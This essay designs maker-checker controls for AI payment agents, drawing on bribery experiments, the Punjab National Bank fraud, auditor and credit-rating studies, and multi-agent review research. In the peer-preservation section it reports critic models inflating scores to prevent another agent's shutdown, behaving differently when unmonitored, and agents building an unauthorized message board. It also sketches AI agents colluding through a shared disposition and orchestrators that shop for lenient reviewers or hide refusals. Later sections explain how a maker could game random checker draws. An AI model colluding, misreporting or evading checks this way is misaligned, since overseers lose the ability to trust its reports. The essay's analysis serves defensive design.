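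In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had one agent write code, a second review it, and a third, the critic, challenge the review before the first agent made any changes. On 105 programming problems, an agent working alone solved 77%, as did an agent with a reviewer, while the system with both a reviewer and a critic solved 87%. The critic may not account for all of the improvement, because the full system could revise the code repeatedly, whereas the agent with only a reviewer could revise it once.

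The critic did worse in a second test, in which agents reviewed 100 real code changes and a model compared their comments with those of human reviewers. The F1 score falls when the agents miss problems the humans raised and when they raise problems the humans did not. A reviewer working alone scored 0.495, and one with a critic scored 0.457. In one case the reviewer approved the code, but the critic spotted a real bug. The reviewer dismissed the objection without pointing to any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. The agents had to agree, and the easiest way for the critic to do that was to yield.

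Qiu and Gill then changed the rules so that the critic had to say whether it was citing code or only raising a concern, and the reviewer could answer a concern only by citing code. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they compared. They wrote the new rules after studying failures on the same 100 code changes, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

Agarwal's system is closer to the advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory. It searched widely used software for security flaws. For each suspected flaw, some agents argued that it was real and others tried to refute it. The refuting agents at first saw only the claim, not the reasoning behind it. The system rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws, and outside developers later confirmed some of the rest.

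The reviewers made serious errors in both directions. Ten agents told to refute a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, all agreed that it was real. Another agent then ran the software and found that the flaw did not exist. In a different project, the reviewers unanimously rejected a flaw that turned out to be real. Agarwal did not run the system without the instruction to refute, so the instruction's effect is unknown.

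Sceptical reviewers can also do damage. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes an agent that writes code to analyse climate data and other agents that act as hostile reviewers. The reviewers sometimes invented plausible but false physical limits. When two of them made the same false criticism, the coding agent accepted it and introduced errors into correct code. A payments agent might likewise replace a correct account number because two checkers objected to it. A refusal should therefore cite the document that the transfer contradicts, and the changed transfer should be checked again. In four of the *CMIP-Forge* projects, that second check never took place because the coding agent ended the session without formally resubmitting its work after the reviewers asked for changes.

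## Collusion between maker and checker

A checker that gains nothing from approving bad transfers may still approve them if the maker offers it a share of the proceeds. The two are then colluding against the company the check is meant to protect. A second party makes theft harder only if it is difficult to recruit into the theft, and a laboratory experiment found that two people can be easier to corrupt than one.

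### One official or two

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle because they assume two officials are harder to bribe than one. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich. In each round, a client with 12 units of money chose how much to send to an official, and the experimenter tripled that amount. The official could reject the money, or keep it and then decide whether to do the client a favour. The favour earned the client 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost outsiders 24. If the client sent 5 units and got the favour, the client and the official each ended the round with 23.

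The client paid first, so the official could take the money and do nothing. A corrupt deal therefore depended on trust, which participants could build because they kept the same partners for ten rounds.

In some groups, two officials made the decisions together. Each first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange messages. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal.

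Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. They succeeded 47% of the time with two officials who each received the full tripled amount, which gave each of them the same individual incentives as a lone official. They succeeded 42% of the time when the two officials had to split the money.

Requiring both officials to agree should have lowered the success rate if they had decided independently, but many who objected at first gave way. In the version with full payment to each official, the two initially disagreed about the favour in 51 of 160 deals and eventually granted it in 37 of those. If every objector had held out, the success rate would have been 24%, about the same as with one official.

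The messages help explain why they gave way. Schikora sorted them into 132 statements. Of these, 56% were arguments for a strategy that would earn the officials more over time. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others, and somebody usually answered these with an argument about profit.

Pairs also gave clients a reason to pay more, because they granted the favour less often than lone officials after a small bribe and more often after a large one. In Schikora's fitted model, a bribe of 2 units succeeded 15% of the time with a lone official and 9% of the time with a pair whose members each received the full amount. For a bribe of 8 units, the rates were 56% and 72%.

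The study had only 28 pairs of officials, 16 with full payment and 12 with split payment, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The difference between one official and two was statistically significant in both versions.

### Joint decisions and sequential checks

The game differs from maker-checker control in ways that made collusion easier. Both officials received money as soon as the client paid. In a wire room, a dishonest operator has to reveal the plan to the checker and find a way to hand over a share. An honest checker can report this, whereas an official in the game could only vote against a colleague. A checker can also refuse an order without discussing it with the operator.

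Some agent systems create conditions for collusion between maker and checker. Suppose a company rewards its payments agent and checker jointly for each completed transfer, and lets them exchange messages until they agree. Both gain from approval, and either can persuade the other to drop an objection. The company could remove both features by rewarding the agents separately and having the checker record its verdict before any discussion.

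Other experiments have had mixed results. In one, two people had to agree on the bribe to offer, so the four-eyes rule applied to the briber. The rule had no effect when participants played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. So repetition does not always help the corrupt side, although two people deciding whether to offer a bribe may behave differently from two deciding whether to accept one.

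Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the principle significantly reduced corruption because it made bribers less certain of the outcome. The benefit disappeared when the experiment included intermediaries who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept.

These results may differ because a second official deters bribery only while the briber cannot predict what that official will do. Schikora's clients played ten rounds with the same pair of officials, so they could learn how the two behaved. In an agent system, an orchestrator that keeps a record of which checkers approved doubtful transfers could act as the intermediary, even if its only goal was to speed up the work.

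### The price of a checker's silence

In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole published a model of collusion between a worker and a supervisor who reports on the worker to an owner. The worker can pay the supervisor to hide what they find. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) uses a model of this kind to study managers and the auditors who check them. A simplified version shows how much a company would have to pay a checker to report a bad transfer.

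Suppose the checker has discovered that a transfer is bad, and the maker knows this. If the checker stays silent, the maker gains *G*. If it reports the transfer, the maker gains nothing and suffers a penalty *P*. The maker would therefore pay up to *G* + *P* for silence. Secret payments are awkward to make and to spend, so let each dollar paid be worth only *k* dollars to the checker, where *k* is between 0 and 1. If the company pays a reward *w* for the report, the checker does at least as well by reporting when:

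w ≥ k(G + P)

For example, suppose the maker gains $10,000 from the transfer and faces a penalty worth $5,000, such as losing a job. If half the value of a secret payment is lost, the most the maker can offer is worth $7,500 to the checker, so the company must offer a reward of at least $7,500.

A heavier penalty for the maker makes collusion more expensive to prevent. If the penalty rises to $15,000, the maker will pay up to $25,000 for silence, and the necessary reward rises to $12,500. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, too, a harsher punishment raises the bribe that the manager may offer, and so the cost of preventing collusion. The heavier penalty may still discourage misconduct, but when misconduct does occur, the checker will be more tempted to take a bribe.

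To avoid rewarding needless refusals, the company should pay only when other evidence confirms that the transfer was bad.

Paying enough to prevent collusion may cost more than it saves, because the company cannot tell which checkers need the reward. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996), some auditors are honest and others are not, and the company has to reward both kinds for refusing a bribe. Suppose only three of the 12 checkers in the running example would take a bribe, and the checkers discover 100 bad transfers, spread evenly among them. Paying a $7,500 reward for each transfer would cost $750,000. Without rewards, the three corrupt checkers would let through 25 transfers and the company would lose $250,000. But this calculation leaves out deterrence. Makers who learn that a quarter of the checkers take bribes will probably attempt more thefts.

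The maker can also bribe the checker before there is anything to report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between paying a supervisor to misreport a finding and paying one to stop looking. The second kind is harder to prove, because a checker who never opened the invoice has no finding to hide and merely looks careless. A reward for reporting can still help, since a checker who agrees not to look gives up the chance of earning it.

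### A second checker from outside

Kofman and Lawarree compare internal auditors, who cost nothing in their model but may collude, with external ones, who cost money but never collude. In the example, suppose an outsider re-examines a share *s* of approved transfers and always detects the bad ones. When the outsider finds a bad transfer, the maker loses the money and suffers the penalty after all, and the checker suffers a penalty *F* for staying silent.

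Silence is now worth less to the maker, because it works only when the outsider does not examine the transfer. The checker also risks a penalty. It does at least as well by reporting when:

w + sF ≥ k(1 − s)(G + P)

Suppose the penalty *F* is $20,000 and the outsider examines 20% of transfers. The bribe is now worth at most $6,000 to the checker, and the expected penalty is $4,000, so a reward of $2,000 is enough. If the outsider examines 30%, the bribe is worth at most $5,250 and the expected penalty is $6,000, so the company doesn't need to pay a reward.

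The outsider can therefore prevent collusion without checking everything, provided the maker and the first checker can't tell which transfers it will examine. The calculation also assumes the outsider is honest and competent. If the maker can bribe the outsider, theft still costs more because there are two people to pay, but an outsider that never finds anything gives no protection. The reasoning applies only to a checker that cares about being penalized. A company can dismiss an employee or sue an audit firm, but it is unclear what an AI agent would lose.

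### The Punjab National Bank fraud

In early 2018, Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large state-owned bank in India, told investigators that staff at a Mumbai branch had issued fraudulent guarantees to firms linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi. The guarantees were letters of undertaking, in which PNB promised to repay an overseas bank if the customer did not.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *GOI v. Nirav Modi judgment* (2022), an English ruling on Modi's extradition, summarizes bank officials' evidence about the normal procedure for guarantees. The customer applied with documents such as invoices and shipping papers. The head of the branch approved the guarantee if the customer had enough credit or put up cash worth 110% of the amount. Staff then sent the guarantee to the overseas bank through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions. At the same time, they recorded it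 in PNB's core banking system, the bank's main ledger, and charged a commission.

According to Firstpost's *Punjab National Bank fraud case*, every SWIFT message required at least three officials: a maker, a checker and an authorizer. But the charge sheet from India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) describes one official doing two of these jobs. The Hindu's *Choksi firms caused over ₹130-cr. loss in 2017* (2018) quotes the charge sheet on ten guarantees that the branch issued on one day to companies owned by Mehul Choksi, Modi's uncle. Manoj Kharat was "maker and verifier", and Gokulnath Shetty was the authorizer.

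According to the Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai's *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025), Shetty was a deputy manager in the branch's foreign exchange department and Kharat was a single window operator, a more junior post. If the charge sheet is right, Kharat filled two of the three positions and Shetty filled the third. That arrangement breaks the separation rule and leaves the checker without independent authority. In Astro Awani's *Eyes wide shut*, an uncle of Kharat's tells Reuters that his nephew was only following orders from superiors and did not know what he was doing.

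The fraud may not even have required two people. Shetty told investigators that he had, without permission, obtained the password for authorizing guarantees and shared it with others, including directors of Modi's companies, according to the Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018). Anyone with that password could have appeared in the system as the bank's authorizer.

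Investigators concluded that bank officials had fraudulently issued 1,214 guarantees worth about $3.73 billion between 2011 and 2017. The firms used new guarantees to repay earlier loans, so for years no overseas bank had a reason to complain. When the scheme stopped, 150 guarantees worth about $1 billion were outstanding.

### The missing reconciliation

The overseas banks acted on the SWIFT messages, but PNB tracked its debts through its core banking system, which was not linked to SWIFT. Staff could therefore send a guarantee without recording it in the ledger. The English judge found that the only reasonable explanation for the missing entries was that they misled the bank and kept it from detecting the fraud.

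Comparing the SWIFT messages with the ledger would have revealed guarantees that had no matching entry. In August 2016, the Reserve Bank of India warned banks about a similar fraud at another state-owned bank. It advised them to consider linking the two systems and to require a third level of authorization for large transactions. One of its officers later told investigators that PNB should have been comparing SWIFT messages with the ledger every day. The CBI alleges that PNB did not, and that senior executives failed to act on the warnings. In September 2025, the Special CBI Court discharged one of them, a former executive director. Prosecutors accepted that the director had played no part in issuing the guarantees.

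The extra level of authorization would have been a weak remedy by itself. The third person might have been another accomplice, or Shetty might have obtained that person's password. A daily comparison is harder to defeat because the conspirators would have to alter one of the records or corrupt whoever compared them. It happens after the message is sent, so it might not have stopped the first guarantee, but it could have stopped most of the hundreds that followed.

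Other records could also have exposed the fraud. The branch charged only about 3% of the commission due on the 150 outstanding guarantees. An employee of Modi's group said that Shetty used to hand back the bank's original application documents a few days after receiving them, which left auditors with less to examine.

The scheme came to light after Shetty retired in May 2017, which is an argument for changing the checker from time to time. In January 2018, the firms asked for more guarantees, and PNB officials asked for a full cash deposit. The firms replied that they had used the same credit facility for years, but the bank found no record of anyone approving the facility.

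Modi's lawyers argued in England that the bank had known about the borrowing all along and that the case was a commercial dispute. The judge rejected this argument but had to decide only whether the evidence established a case to answer, not whether Modi was guilty. In March 2026, a higher court refused to reopen Modi's appeal against extradition, according to 3 Raymond Buildings' *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026).

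A company that uses payment agents can run the same comparison with ordinary software. Each day, the software would take the list of outgoing payments directly from the bank and match it against the approvals, the ledger and the original purchase orders. Checking against approvals alone is not enough, because a colluding checker's approval looks the same as an honest checker's. Neither the maker nor the checker should be able to change these records or the software.

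### Reviewers that protect other agents

The PNB case and the bribery experiments involve people who gained from a corrupt deal or took orders from somebody who did. Experiments with AI agents suggest that a reviewer may favour another agent without either reason. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested this by asking a critic agent to score another agent's work when a low score would lead to the other agent's shutdown.

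*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes two of the tasks. In one, the critic summarized a year of financial results for another agent and graded them from A to C. The results showed steady losses, so an honest critic following the company's guidelines would have given a C, which would trigger the shutdown. In the other, the critic scored 20 outputs against a benchmark, and the researchers had chosen outputs that an honest critic would fail.

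The critic also had a company file or a summary in its memory describing its past work with the other agent, including a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. Potter and colleagues found that critics sometimes inflated the other agent's results and were more likely to protect an agent that had been a good partner. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt had not mentioned protecting other agents (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

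The replication tested five of the original models: Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. As critics, all five favoured the other agent even when the relationship had been poor, and favoured it more when the relationship had been good. For most tasks, the effect had the same direction as in the original study, but its size matched less consistently. Across the behaviours the replication covered, rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again. A company therefore has to measure this tendency in the model it uses, and again when the provider changes the model.

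The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this test, critics were about as protective of the person as of the agent. This is evidence against AI systems being especially loyal to each other. The results are consistent with a general reluctance to harm a colleague, though neither study established the cause.

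Not every model behaves this way. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave shutdown decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Some models worked around the shutdown, some openly refused to take part, and some complied fully. Open refusal by a checker is much less dangerous than a false score, because the company can see that it needs another checker.

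Monitoring the critic may not prevent collusion. Fortune reports that some critics graded accurately when they believed people were monitoring them and altered the scores when they believed nobody was. Such a critic would perform better in an announced test than in daily use.

In these experiments, a bad score had an unusually serious consequence. A payments checker normally decides only whether one transfer goes through, so it may have less reason to be lenient. But if the company shuts down any payments agent with too many refused transfers, each refusal brings the maker closer to being shut down. The company could reduce the pressure by keeping that policy, the maker's identity and any record of their past work together out of the checker's context. This would probably not remove the bias completely, since critics favoured even agents with poor records.

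### Collusion without a deal

AI agents that share a disposition can collude without communicating or offering each other anything. Suppose the maker and the checker both tend to put the survival of other agents above the company's rules. The maker drafts a transfer that helps another agent avoid shutdown, perhaps by renewing a server contract that the company has cancelled. The checker recognizes the purpose and approves the transfer.

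In terms of the earlier condition, the maker's payment no longer matters. Let *v* be the value that the checker itself places on the transfer going through. It now does at least as well by reporting when:

w + sF ≥ v

Making secret payments difficult no longer protects the company, because *k* has disappeared from the condition. The company also can't estimate the necessary reward from what the maker stands to gain. Outside inspection still helps if the checker responds to penalties, but otherwise it can only catch the payments afterwards.

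Cutting off communication does not prevent this kind of collusion either, although it is still worth doing to prevent the kind Schikora observed. It may also be difficult to enforce. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* describes an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents built a message board and took other actions to help one another, all without authorization. Two copies of the same model might not need a message board, because each could work out which unusual invoice reference the other would choose as a signal, though these experiments did not show this.

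An ordinary test of error correlation could easily fail to detect a disposition that the maker and checker share. A checker that misses 10% of bad invoices in a random sample may look reliable, yet it could approve every bad transfer that serves the shared aim. Those transfers might be too rare to affect the average. The company would have to test the checker on transfers that a dishonest maker would want approved, including some that would protect another agent, and make the tests hard to distinguish from real work.

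Choosing checkers at random protects against a maker that has arrangements with a few of them, but it doesn't help if all 12 share the maker's disposition. Replacing one copy of a model with another doesn't help with a shared disposition either. A model from another developer might have a different disposition, but the replication found the same bias in models from five developers. The company therefore also needs controls that do not depend on an agent's judgement, such as a fixed list of approved payees and a daily comparison with the bank's records.

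## Who chooses the checker

A pool of 12 checkers, nine of them honest, gives little protection if bad transfers keep going to the other three. Whether that happens depends on who or what picks the checker, which might be the maker, a manager who wants the work finished, a neutral rule or a random draw. No study compares all four, but a field experiment in India shows that a lot can change when a company no longer chooses its own inspector.

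### What each selector would do

A dishonest maker would always pick a compromised checker. Even an honest maker has some reason to prefer a lenient checker, because every refusal means more work.

A manager who isn't trying to let bad transfers through can end up making the same choice. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are bad. If an honest checker approves 10 of those and wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones, it approves 865 transfers in all. A compromised checker approves all 1,000. A manager who judges checkers by how much work gets finished would soon be using only the compromised ones. In the sepsis experiment, a manager did appoint a useful safety lead, but the candidates were all alike, so the experiment didn't test whether a manager would choose a good checker over a bad one.

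A neutral rule, such as having the checkers take turns, does not favor any result. But a maker that can see whose turn is next can hold back a bad transfer until a compromised checker is next, which happens three times in every 12 transfers.

The maker can't predict a properly random draw, but the draw doesn't account for skill, so it may assign a Korean invoice to a checker that can't read Korean. The company could draw only from checkers that can read Korean. But if there is only one and it is compromised, a dishonest maker can be sure of getting that checker by finding a Korean invoice.

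### Plants that hired their own auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to send the state regulator an annual environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler fumes.

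Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for filing a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements and made up the figures.

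The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these backchecks but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
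- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise backchecks at plants still under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

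### False reports and pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler fumes, but 59% of the backcheck readings were above it. Suspiciously, some 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range that let a plant pass without looking remarkably clean. In the backchecks, 19% of readings fell in that range.

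Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A few plants with extremely high readings account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mostly in wastewater, with no clear change in air pollution.

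The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the cuts came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations, since honest reports gave the other plants less reason to clean up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

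### Why the auditors changed

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems at once. These same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore did not depend on honest firms replacing dishonest ones. When plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brought in business, so even a firm capable of honest work had a reason to falsify its readings.

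The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because they came as a package and the sample was too small to test them separately. There is some evidence that the bonus helped. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but something else might have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, backchecks would have been a weak incentive, because lenient auditors would still have won contracts. Random assignment would not have been enough if the fee had not covered the cost of taking measurements. Without backchecks, an auditor could have pocketed the higher fee or shared it with the plant.

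The result is therefore strong evidence for the package, weaker evidence for random assignment by itself, and even weaker evidence that the assignment had to be random. Plants would also have lost the power to replace a strict auditor if the regulator had worked down an alphabetical list. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

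The audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of. The question of who should choose the auditor now arises for AI developers too, as six of them have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Desai (2026), whose firm sells such assessments, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the underlying accord does not define what makes an auditor independent.

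### Shopping for credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings and can choose which agencies to use. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimates how generously each agency tends to rate a particular firm. New bonds were more likely to have ratings from agencies biased in the firm's favour, especially when the bond had only one rating. Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until after selling the bond.

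These effects were strongest for complex bonds, which are harder to rate. Agencies can reasonably disagree more about them, so an issuer has more to gain from choosing among agencies. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to be downgraded or to default later. Investors allowed for the bias, which limited the damage. Payment software, by contrast, treats an approval from a lenient checker the same as any other.

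An issuer can benefit even if it never switches agencies, since an agency may be generous to keep the issuer's business. The Gujarat auditors had a similar incentive. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2013) found that some issuers of European asset-backed and mortgage-backed securities got better ratings than credit risk explained. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, studied companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

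### Authors who suggest their reviewers

Authors have less control in scientific publishing, where many journals ask them to suggest reviewers but the editor decides whom to invite. *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) examined 7,965 manuscripts from the neuroscience section of *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. Editors invited just under half of the reviewers that authors suggested.

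The journal accepted 89% of manuscripts when authors had suggested all the reviewers, 67% when the editor had found all of them, and 79% when there were some of each. These figures alone don't prove that the suggested reviewers were lenient, because editors may have relied on suggestions more for good papers.

A better test compares the two kinds of reviewer on the same manuscript. On a scale of rejection, major revision, minor revision and acceptance, the suggested reviewers were more favourable by 0.22 of a step in this test and by 0.36 of a step across all manuscripts. Differences between manuscripts may therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

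A favourable reviewer may still be right, perhaps because authors suggest people who understand the work. In *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?*, Wager, Parkin and Tamber (2006) had two raters assess 100 pairs of reviews from medical journals without knowing who had suggested each reviewer. According to Acuna and colleagues, the study found no significant difference in quality. Authors therefore seem able to find reviewers who are competent as well as more favourable.

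Editors may partly correct for this. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* found that suggested reviewers made more favourable recommendations at all three journals it covered. At two of them, the other reviewers' recommendations better predicted the editor's final decision. At *PLOS ONE*, any correction was too small to equalize the acceptance rates, and the journal stopped using author suggestions in 2014.

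Openness did not solve the problem either. Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?*, studied 552 manuscripts at a journal that publishes the exchanges between authors and reviewers. Acuna and colleagues report that author-suggested reviewers there were still 30% to 42% more favourable. A company should therefore be wary of letting a payments agent recommend a checker, even if somebody else makes the final choice and keeps a full record.

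### Trying again until a loan passes

A maker can also influence a neutral rule's decisions if it supplies the information the rule uses. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank. Loan officers entered details such as income and debts. Software then rated each application from 1 (the best) to 24 and automatically rejected any rated worse than a cut-off.

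Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating as often as they liked. Their bonuses depended on how much they lent, not on whether customers repaid. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt, although a little-used risk system had stored every attempt.

In one case from May 2009, an officer entered a loan request for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The application failed because its rating was 12 and the cut-off was 11. The officer raised the recorded income to €1,950 and lowered the recorded debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer put the figure back to €10,000 and made the loan.

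The pattern suggests that many repeated attempts were not honest corrections, though some no doubt were. In January 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11. Before the change, applications that first scored 14 averaged 2.09 attempts, and those that first scored 15 averaged 3.23. After the change, the jump moved to the new cut-off, with an average of 1.93 attempts for a first score of 11 and 2.76 for a first score of 12.

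Default rates are stronger evidence. Before the change, 12.15% of loans that reached a rating of 14 after more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those that reached it in one or two. Corrections should have made the ratings more accurate, so extra attempts should not have predicted defaults. The number of attempts made no significant difference away from the cut-off, where officers had little to gain by changing the details.

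The bank checked the documents for a random sample of loans afterwards, but that did not prevent the manipulation. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, estimates that volume-based incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

At this bank, a poor rating meant rejection. Where a poor rating sends a case to a human or agent for review, the same trick lets the maker choose whether to be checked. Suppose the payments company sends only transfers with a high risk score to a checker. If the score depends on the payments agent's own description of the payee and purpose, the agent can reword the description until the score is low enough to avoid review. The software should instead calculate the score from records the agent can't edit, and treat a high number of attempts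 as a warning sign.

### One checker, two or five

A random draw doesn't rely on the maker's information, so the protection it gives is easier to calculate. A single draw from the company's pool has a 25% chance of picking a compromised checker.

If the company draws two checkers together and both must approve, a bad transfer is certain to pass only when both are compromised. Three of the 66 possible pairs consist of two compromised checkers, so the chance of drawing such a pair is about 4.5%.

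The compromised checkers control a panel of five that decides by majority only if all three are on it. The other two seats can then go to any two of the nine honest checkers, so this happens in 36 of the 792 possible panels, which is again about 4.5%.

The two arrangements differ because honest checkers make mistakes. Under the table's assumptions, each honest checker approves 10% of bad transfers and refuses 5% of good ones, independently of the others, and the compromised checkers approve everything.

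| Selection | Compromised checkers control the result | Bad transfers approved | Good transfers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dishonest maker picks one | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random draw of one | 25% | 32.5% | 3.8% |
| Random draw of two, both must approve | 4.5% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Random draw of five, majority decides | 4.5% | 15.8% | Less than 0.1% |

The pair stops more bad transfers than the panel because one honest refusal is enough to block a transfer. On a panel with two compromised members, a mistake by any one of the three honest members lets a bad transfer through. The panel almost never blocks a good transfer, but it needs five reviews per transfer. For large payments, where a theft costs far more than a delay, the pair looks like the better choice. If honest checkers tend to make the same mistakes, both arrangements will approve more bad transfers than the table shows.

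Random selection also helps the company find its compromised checkers. When a manager picks the checkers, one that never refuses may just have been given easy cases. With random draws, every checker gets a similar mix of cases over time. In the earlier example, where 10% of transfers were bad, an honest checker would approve 86.5% of all transfers, so it would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of approving 50 in a row. A compromised checker could avoid standing out by refusing some good transfers, so the company would still need to re-examine some approvals.

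### How a maker can defeat the draw

These figures assume that each bad transfer gets one draw. If the maker can resubmit a refused transfer and get a fresh draw, its chance of meeting at least one compromised checker in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − 3/12)ⁿ

If each draw has a 25% chance of selecting a compromised checker, four attempts give a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of drawing at least one. Including mistakes by honest checkers raises the chance of approval to 79%. Requiring two checkers per attempt helps, but four attempts still raise the chance of drawing a compromised pair from 4.5% to 17%.

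Sending a resubmitted transfer to somebody who has not seen it before makes it more likely to reach a compromised checker, because each refusal removes an honest checker from the draw. The chance of meeting a compromised checker within four attempts rises to 75%, and by the tenth attempt it is a certainty.

Refusals therefore have to be binding. A corrected transfer should go back to the checker that refused the original, and the maker should not be able to avoid that checker by cancelling the transfer and drafting a near copy. The software can detect copies by comparing the invoice, the payee and the purchase order.

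Honest checkers make mistakes too, so the company may want to allow one appeal. Suppose it draws two of the other 11 checkers for the appeal and requires both to approve. Since an honest checker refused first, three of those 11 are compromised, and the chance that both drawn checkers are compromised is 5.5%. Allowing the appeal raises the overall chance that compromised checkers decide the case from 25% to about 29%, a much smaller increase than unlimited resubmission would cause.

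The software should draw a checker only after the maker has submitted a final version of the transfer. If it draws checkers for the next four transfers in advance, there is a 68% chance that at least one checker is compromised, and a maker that can see the list can save its bad transfer for that checker. If the maker withdraws a transfer after learning who will check it, the software should treat the withdrawal as a refusal.

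The maker also must not be able to influence the source of randomness. Suppose the software derives its choice from the transfer's reference number. A maker that knows the formula and can set the number needs only about four tries to find one that selects a compromised checker. A random-number generator that the maker can neither read nor reset avoids this problem.

The draw also has to come from a pool that the maker can't add its own checkers to. If the payments agent could add 12 checkers that it controlled to the list, 15 of the 24 would be on its side, and a random draw would pick one of them 62.5% of the time.

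### An orchestrator that recruits a reviewer

Suppose the company tells an orchestrator to pay 40 invoices by Friday. The orchestrator has the payments agent draft the transfers, then looks for a reviewer. Because it is responsible for getting the work done, it is at best in the position of the manager who wants the work finished. If it told the payments agent what to pay, it is also one of the makers.

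The orchestrator's choices can weaken the check even without a dishonest goal. If it has a record of which reviewers let earlier jobs finish on time, it may keep choosing the lenient ones. If a review is unfavorable, it may conclude that the reviewer misunderstood and recruit another, which gives the work another chance to pass. And if it reports only the final verdict, the company will not see the earlier refusals, just as the bank's official records omitted the failed loan ratings. These are inferences from the human cases, since none of those studies involved AI agents.

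The orchestrator might also decide how much computing time the reviewer gets. The Gujarat plants paid too little for a proper audit, and an orchestrator trying to save money could likewise leave its reviewer too little time to open the contract. Good instructions would not make up for this. The company should set the budget for each check itself and pay for it separately from the job.

The orchestrator can still decide when the work is ready for review. Its request should go to separate software that locks the draft, draws the checker and supplies the invoice and contract from the company's records. The checker should send its verdict straight to the payment software, with a copy to the orchestrator so it can arrange corrections.

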